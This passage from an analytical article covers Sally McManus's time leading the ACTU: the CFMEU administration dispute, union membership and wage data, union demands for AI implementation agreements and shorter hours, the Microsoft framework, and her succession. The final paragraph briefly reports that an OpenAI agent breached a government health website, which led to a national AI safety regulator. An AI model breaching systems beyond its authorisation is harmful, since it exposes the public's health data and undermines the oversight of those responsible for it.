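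Some unions thought the ACTU should not have supported this. The Electrical Trades Union (ETU, 2024) said courts should deal with crime and that Parliament had "legislated outcomes" without a trial. It stopped paying affiliation fees to the ACTU. Its parent, the Communications, Electrical and Plumbing Union, which represents about 100,000 workers, voted on 5 September to leave the ACTU, according to Green Left's *As solidarity builds for CFMEU under attack, ACTU defends Labor*. The High Court upheld the law in June 2025, which settled whether Parliament had the power to act. But the ETU had also objected that the law was unfair, and Parliament did remove elected leaders before any court had tested the allegations against them.

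McManus replied in a video that September. Meehan reported in *Self-serving CFMEU leaders ruined union* that she said the ACTU had asked the accused officials to stand aside during investigations and then asked the union to accept voluntary administration, but its leaders had put their own interests first. Grenfell disputes this, saying the union was negotiating with the Fair Work Commission over an administrator when the government intervened. Grenfell also says McManus did not answer Setka's allegation that there was a deal to spare the union if he and others resigned.

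Other critics thought union and Labor leaders had waited too long. The Guardian column *Leaders had many chances to scrutinise the CFMEU before now* argued that the abuse of power had been growing for years and that some in Labor and the unions had long wanted to intervene. Bray thought it was hard to tell from the outside whether the ACTU should have moved sooner. McManus did confront Setka early, and it did her some harm, but she confronted him over his personal conduct. The ACTU could have suspended the division then but did not. When she refused to disown the union in 2017, the issue was illegal strikes rather than kickbacks, though her refusal probably made a later break more awkward.

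McManus said in August 2026 that police had warned her of threats and that she had spent time away from Melbourne for her safety. In *Michelle Grattan & Sally McManus*, she blamed much of the corruption on layers of subcontractors who each take a cut, sometimes using violence. If she is right, replacing union officials will not be enough to end it.

The administration has been slow. By November 2026 it had sacked 151 of the union's 320 employees. According to The Queenslander's *‘It’s a disaster’* (2026), Irving, who had reported death threats, resigned in April, and his successor, Michael Crosby, said interference from former leaders could prolong the administration beyond five years. A Victorian royal commission was examining an estimate that misconduct had cost the state's taxpayers up to $15 billion. In Queensland, a former premier apologised after an inquiry condemned a signature policy,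 according to The Queenslander's *Former premier apologises after scathing union findings* (2026).

### Membership, wages and assessments

When McManus announced her departure in 2026, the ACTU claimed that workers had gained 47 new rights under the Albanese government and that union membership had grown for the first time "in decades". The 47 is the ACTU's own count, which treats a narrow procedural right as equal to a new system of bargaining.

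The claim about membership is partly right. In 2016, just before McManus took over, 15.7 per cent of employees belonged to a union. That share fell to 14.6 per cent in 2018 and 14.3 per cent in 2020, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Trade union membership*, and to a record low of 12.5 per cent in 2022. It rose to 13.1 per cent in 2024, the first increase since 2011, according to the bureau's *Trade union membership, August 2024* (2024). The bureau's figures imply that the number of members grew by about 7 per cent between 2020 and 2024, from 1.49 million to 1.59 million, while the number of employees grew by 16 per cent. The bureau had not published a newer survey by the end of November 2026.

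Young people accounted for much of the recent rise. Membership among workers aged 15 to 24 grew by 53 per cent in two years, according to *Young workers powering growth in union membership*, published by the nurses' union, the ANMF. But they started from a low base, and in 2024 only 7.3 per cent of employees aged 20 to 24 belonged to a union. The new laws can explain only part of the increase, because several had barely begun, or had not begun, when the bureau did its survey in August 2024. McManus said people were joining to get higher wages during a cost-of-living crisis.

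Bray judged McManus and O'Neil effective leaders who had kept the unions united and influenced the Albanese government's agenda. Their influence is easy to see in the laws, but the claim of unity is more doubtful because a union representing 100,000 workers voted to leave.

The harshest assessment, the World Socialist Web Site's *The pro-business record of departing Australian union chiefs McManus and O’Neil* (2026), calls the praise for the pair "fraudulent" and accuses them of holding back workers' struggles on behalf of governments and business. The site believes this is the role of union officials, so it would probably have said much the same about any ACTU Secretary.

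Its complaint about wages is better supported. Grenfell wrote that real wages fell by 4.8 per cent over the four years to 2024. Bray, who is far more sympathetic to McManus, also wrote that real wages and living standards had fallen over the previous five years. The ACTU says the new laws increased wages, and they did for some groups, such as childcare and labour hire workers. But prices rose faster than most people's pay, though much of that inflation came before the laws took effect.

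## AI becomes an ACTU demand, and McManus leaves office

The ACTU began asking for laws on AI in 2024, and by mid-2025 AI was one of its main demands. Much of its AI programme grew out of older union demands about technology at work. Assistant Secretary Joseph Mitchell, rather than McManus, presented a good deal of it in public.

The Minerals Council of Australia (MCA), which lobbies for mining companies, listed and opposed several of the ACTU's earlier positions in a briefing, *Proposals to use AI to expand union control in the workplace* (2025). The ACTU wanted employers to consult workers before finally deciding to introduce new technology. It wanted workers and unions to be able to refuse AI in certain situations if they decided it was against the public interest, a position the Australian Financial Review (2025) reported in June. It also wanted workers to be able to challenge any decision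 that affected them, including one that relied on AI, inside the company and before an outside body.

This right to challenge decisions matters most where software sets rosters, tracks how fast people work or picks out staff for discipline, because both the worker and the manager may be unaware of the reason for a decision. Gig workers had won a similar right in 2024 to challenge unfair removal from an app.

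In 2024 the ACTU gave evidence to a Senate inquiry into AI adoption and argued for legal protections for workers. The government was then deciding which uses of AI to regulate. It proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk settings such as healthcare, infrastructure and law enforcement, according to iTnews' *Union calls for 'mandatory' employee consultations on AI programs*. These rules would cover most employees only if ordinary workplaces counted as high-risk. In November 2024 the Senate committee, chaired by a former head of the transport workers' union, recommended that the definition of high-risk include AI that affects people's rights at work.

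The ACTU also publicised a report estimating that one in three Australians were at risk of losing their jobs to AI by 2030, according to Taylor's *Unions call for worker-centric AI laws*. Such estimates generally count jobs whose tasks AI could do, but employers may keep or redesign many of those jobs.

### The AI Implementation Agreement

On 29 July 2025, three weeks before a government roundtable on productivity, the ACTU made its most detailed proposal on AI. *Unions seek enforceable agreements on the use of AI* (2025) proposed requiring employers to reach an AI Implementation Agreement with their workforce before introducing the technology. The agreement would have to include guarantees about job security, skills and retraining, make the employer's use of AI transparent, and limit the collection and use of data about staff.

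A new National AI Authority, set up under a national AI Act, would back the agreements. The ACTU also wanted employers without an agreement to lose government funding, such as research and development incentives and public contracts. That penalty would hurt a software company that depends on research incentives but would hardly affect a restaurant chain that receives no public money.

Employers already had a duty to consult, mostly under awards and enterprise agreements. Suppose a bank wants a voice bot to answer customers' calls. Under a standard consultation clause, its managers decide to introduce the bot, tell the staff, and discuss ways to avoid or soften any job losses. They can then go ahead even if the staff object. Under the ACTU's proposal, the bank would first need an agreement that included guarantees about jobs.

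The ACTU said its plan would compel employers to consult workers, but also that it would require them to reach an agreement, which is a different duty. It did not explain in the July announcement what would happen if the two sides could not agree. If the new authority could then set the terms, an employer could still introduce AI over its workers' objections, but if it could not, workers could keep AI out by refusing to sign.

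Innes Willox, chief executive of the employer association Australian Industry Group, objected that the plan would let unions determine "whether and in what ways" industry could adopt AI (O'Neill, 2025, *ACTU's AI ultimatum sets stage for showdown at productivity summit*). He also said it would bury companies in red tape, stifle innovation and reduce productivity, and that governments should not use public contracts to reward businesses that strike deals with unions. The MCA called AI a pretext for undoing the existing rules on consultation.

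Willox's point about control was strong, because the ACTU had not ruled out a deadlock that would work as a veto. His objection to the funding penalty was weaker, because governments already attach conditions to their contracts. The question is whether this condition is a good one. Mitchell took the opposite view on productivity, arguing that AI brings gains when employers involve and protect workers, and that people who fear for their jobs will not embrace it.

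Sources disagree about who made some of these remarks. The nurses' union (ANMF) quoted McManus in *Unions seek enforceable agreements on the use of AI* (2025) as saying that Australia could gain from AI "while protecting the Australian fair go". The ACTU and O'Neill both attributed the same words to Mitchell. CathNews, citing The Age, said Mitchell would present the demand in a speech that day. The words were almost certainly Mitchell's, though McManus led the organisation that issued them.

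### The August 2025 roundtable

McManus went to the Economic Reform Roundtable in Canberra expecting little agreement on AI. After the second day, she claimed a breakthrough with Scott Farquhar, chairman of the Tech Council, which represents technology companies. It concerned paying writers, artists, journalists and academics whose work AI companies use to train their models. Farquhar had recently argued for looser copyright rules on AI training, so agreeing to pay creators would have been a real concession.

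McManus described a more modest agreement to reporters the next day. She said the two sides would give it "a real good go at coming up with a model", Shteyman reported in *Arts sector poised to benefit from AI content deal*. They had agreed to look for a way to pay people but did not yet have one.

Groups representing creators rejected the claim of a breakthrough. They had reason to be wary, because copyright generally lets creators refuse permission or set their own price, and a new payment scheme could replace that right with a fee set by someone else. Nearly a year later, in the ACTU's *Unions welcome PM's AI intervention* (2026), McManus was still accusing developers of stealing creative works. She praised the government for refusing AI companies a copyright exemption and did not mention any deal with the Tech Council.

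McManus still wanted an AI Act but said she cared more about a fair outcome than about the mechanism. Willox, too, found more agreement than he had expected, and said business owners were also "looking at their own future or extinction".

Commonwealth Bank had decided to cut 45 call-centre jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, but it reversed the decision during the roundtable. The bank apologised to the employees and admitted it should have assessed the roles more thoroughly. The case supports the ACTU's argument that employers can misjudge what AI will replace. It also suggests that unions could sometimes win without a new law, although the bank reversed the cuts only after telling 45 people they would lose their jobs.

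On 3 September the ACTU held a symposium in Parliament House, where nurses, actors, bank staff, ride-share drivers and software developers described how AI was affecting their work. *Unions seizing the opportunities of AI and protecting the fair go* (2025) repeated the ACTU's call for agreements and a national authority, but no longer mentioned the loss of government funding.

The government refused the larger demand that November. It chose to rely mainly on existing laws and to set up an AI Safety Institute, according to The Guardian's *Labor Rejects Standalone AI Legislation* (2025).

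### Shorter hours

The ACTU had supported shorter hours before it linked them to AI. In March 2023 its president, Michele O'Neil, backed a trial of a four-day week on full pay, as The New Daily's *ACTU backs shorter work* (2023) reported. She presented it mainly as a way to balance work and life and raise productivity.

In August 2025 the ACTU presented shorter hours as a way for workers to share in the gains from new technology. The ACTU's *Unions to push for shorter working hours, including a four-day work week* (2025) proposed a four-day week where practical and, elsewhere, more rostered days off, longer annual leave or better rosters. Workers would keep their pay, penalty rates and minimum staffing levels. O'Neil said that productivity growth does not automatically raise living standards. The ACTU cited an estimate that average wages would be about 18 per cent higher if they had kept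 pace with productivity since 2000.

McManus told the political journalist Michelle Grattan that "we weren't asking for a change to the workplace laws", according to Glasswings' *Four-day work week?* (2025). She said the ACTU had raised shorter hours in a discussion about who should benefit from productivity growth, including growth that came from using AI to do work with fewer people.

In June 2026 McManus went further and said AI should lead to a "three-day working week" (*ACTU secretary says AI should lead us to 'three-day working week'*, Australian Financial Review, 2026). She argued that workers would trust and accept AI more readily if employers shared the benefits. The remark is best read as a long-term hope, since the ACTU had proposed a four-day week, and only in some industries.

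Willox had calculated that, at the current rate of productivity growth, Australia would need 26 years before people could work one day less a week without economic loss. To produce five days' output in four, workers must produce 25 per cent more per hour, which over 26 years means growth of just under 0.9 per cent a year. A three-day week would require 67 per cent more output per hour, which would take about 60 years at that rate, or 30 years if AI doubled the rate.

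These figures also assume that workers take the whole gain as time off rather than higher pay. That would be a hard choice for people whose real wages had fallen. McManus named the fall in real wages as one of the biggest immediate problems facing her successor.

Trials suggest that shorter hours can themselves raise output per hour, which would shorten the wait. The ACTU cited a study of ten Australian companies in which productivity rose at seven and held steady at the rest. But the sample is small, and companies that expect a shorter week to work are more likely to try one.

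### The Microsoft agreement

On 15 January 2026 the ACTU and Microsoft Australia announced a framework agreement on AI. It has three parts:

- Microsoft will share information about AI with union leaders and workers and help develop training for them.
- The two sides will set up ways for workers to influence how Microsoft designs and deploys AI.
- They will work together on public policy and skills.

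Mitchell signed for the ACTU as Acting Secretary. The agreement is not legally binding. Microsoft describes it as a statement of shared intent that commits both sides to consult in good faith over disputes.

A separate memorandum recognises the right of Microsoft's Australian employees to join a union and have it represent them, according to the ACTU's *Australian Unions and Microsoft sign agreement on Workers' Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The unions that signed it include the ASU, which under McManus had needed a tribunal order to make IBM negotiate.

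The ACTU called the deal a new benchmark, and Microsoft's recognition of unions was unusual for a large technology company. But the framework contains much less than the ACTU had demanded in July. An AI Implementation Agreement would bind the employer that introduces AI and protect the jobs of its staff. Microsoft mostly supplies AI to other employers, so it cannot promise that banks or airlines that buy its software will keep their workers.

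The ACTU therefore also pressed employers to follow existing law. In *AI* (2026), a February notice, Mitchell told employers they must consult as soon as they decide to introduce AI likely to change people's jobs. He promised a coordinated union response to any employer that did not.

### The Forum and the question of a veto

In April, McManus and Mitchell joined the AI Employment and Workplaces Forum, a new body in which ministers, unions and employers discuss AI's effects on work. Rishworth, the workplace minister, chairs the Forum, and Willox is also a member, according to the Australian Government's *AI Employment and Workplaces Forum*. Rishworth also commissioned a review of whether existing workplace laws could deal with AI. On the eve of the Forum's first meeting, the ACTU and the ASU demanded immediate regulation "before the horse has bolted", according to the Australian Financial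 Review's *ACTU, ASU Call on Employment Minister Amanda Rishworth to Put AI Safeguards* (2026).

HCAMag's *Government moves to rein in workplace AI* reported that Rishworth ruled out a union veto over AI but left open the possibility of new rules. Unions had also asked for six months' notice of job cuts related to AI. Rishworth preferred to give employees a say through enterprise bargaining. That would help where a union was strong enough to win a clause on AI, but it would do little for workplaces without an agreement.

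On 15 July Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an Office of AI in his own department and a plan for national AI standards. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that legislation was due in early 2027 and would require AI companies to pay Australian creators. McManus welcomed the plan and said that data centres should not raise workers' power bills, and that Australians distrusted AI because nobody had guaranteed them a share of its benefits.

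In the same statement McManus said unions did not want to veto the use of technology, "only to veto the harm it could cause". This addressed the fear that unions would block AI altogether, but it left open who would decide what counted as harm. Call centre staff would have a veto over a voice bot if they could stop it because it would eliminate jobs, but not if a regulator made that decision. The ACTU's earlier demand for a right to refuse AI was closer to giving staff a veto, so McManus had either softened the policy or found a more acceptable way to describe it.

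### What McManus said about job losses

In an August 2026 interview with Grattan, after announcing her departure, McManus gave her fullest account of what AI might do to jobs. Asked whether unions would demand tougher rules, she pointed out that employers already had to consult before dismissing people because of new technology. She said AI redundancies were happening at technology companies and did not yet appear to have spread further.

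If they did spread, she said, the country would need far more than "we'll consult and then you lose your job". The existing approach assumes that a worker who loses one job can find another. If AI had removed similar jobs everywhere, consultation would only give people notice that they were about to be unemployed.

In that case, McManus said, unions would demand shorter hours without loss of pay, and the government could act to bring them in. She also suggested free retraining and student debt relief for people displaced by AI, but described these as ideas rather than settled demands.

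A team of five illustrates her case for shorter hours. If AI takes over a fifth of the team's work, the employer can dismiss one person or let all five work four days for the same pay. The second choice saves every job, but the employer has paid for the AI without reducing its wage bill. A competitor that dismisses a fifth of its staff can then charge less. A common rule for all employers would prevent such undercutting within Australia, but not by competitors abroad.

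McManus was less demanding here than the ACTU had been in July 2025, when it wanted guarantees about jobs before an employer introduced any AI. Her condition also has a practical weakness, because many people will already have lost their jobs by the time governments have proof of displacement across the economy.

The evidence was broadly consistent with her view that mass displacement had not begun, but the effects extended beyond technology companies. DEWR, the federal workplace department, found that employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by 5.6 per cent between November 2022 and February 2026, compared with 9.5 per cent in the least exposed fifth. It cautioned that this was not definitive evidence that AI had caused job losses, and that the result depended partly on modelling choices.

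Those figures predate several large rounds of redundancies. HCAMag reported that the technology companies Atlassian and WiseTech, along with Bendigo and Adelaide Bank, had explicitly linked job cuts to AI and automation. In November, the ACTU's *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation* cited 850 job cuts at Qantas and sackings at the banks NAB and ANZ. Qantas was outsourcing work as well as using more AI, so AI cannot account for all of its cuts.

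McManus does not appear to have spoken publicly about humans losing control of AI. She did not raise it at the roundtable, in her July 2026 statement or in the August interview. She came closest in 2025, when she said she did not want a few foreign billionaires "controlling things". That was a complaint about who owns the technology, and does not suggest she feared AI would act against its owners' wishes.

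### Departure and succession

McManus and O'Neil announced on 27 July 2026 that they would step down so that a new generation could take the movement forward, according to SBS News' *ACTU leaders Sally McManus and Michele O'Neil to step aside* (2026). McManus told Grattan that she had been a union leader for 22 years, and that the pandemic years were "worth double". She left on 28 August, and the Executive filled the vacancy, as it had when she first took the job, until Congress could hold an election in 2027. Her successor, Melissa Donnelly, quickly took up the subject McManus had left alone. In *AI tech pioneers' fears of AI beyond human control*, Donnelly (2026) cited warnings from the leaders of AI companies and called for a licensing system for AI models, with regular safety audits, compulsory reporting of major incidents and the power to ban unsafe models from Australia. On 10 November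 Albanese announced plans for a regulator that would enforce safety standards on companies developing the most advanced AI. He was responding to an OpenAI agent's breach of a government health website in June, according to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The planned standards cover security, serious risks and rapid reporting of incidents, which is part of what Donnelly asked for. The government had not yet set out the penalties.
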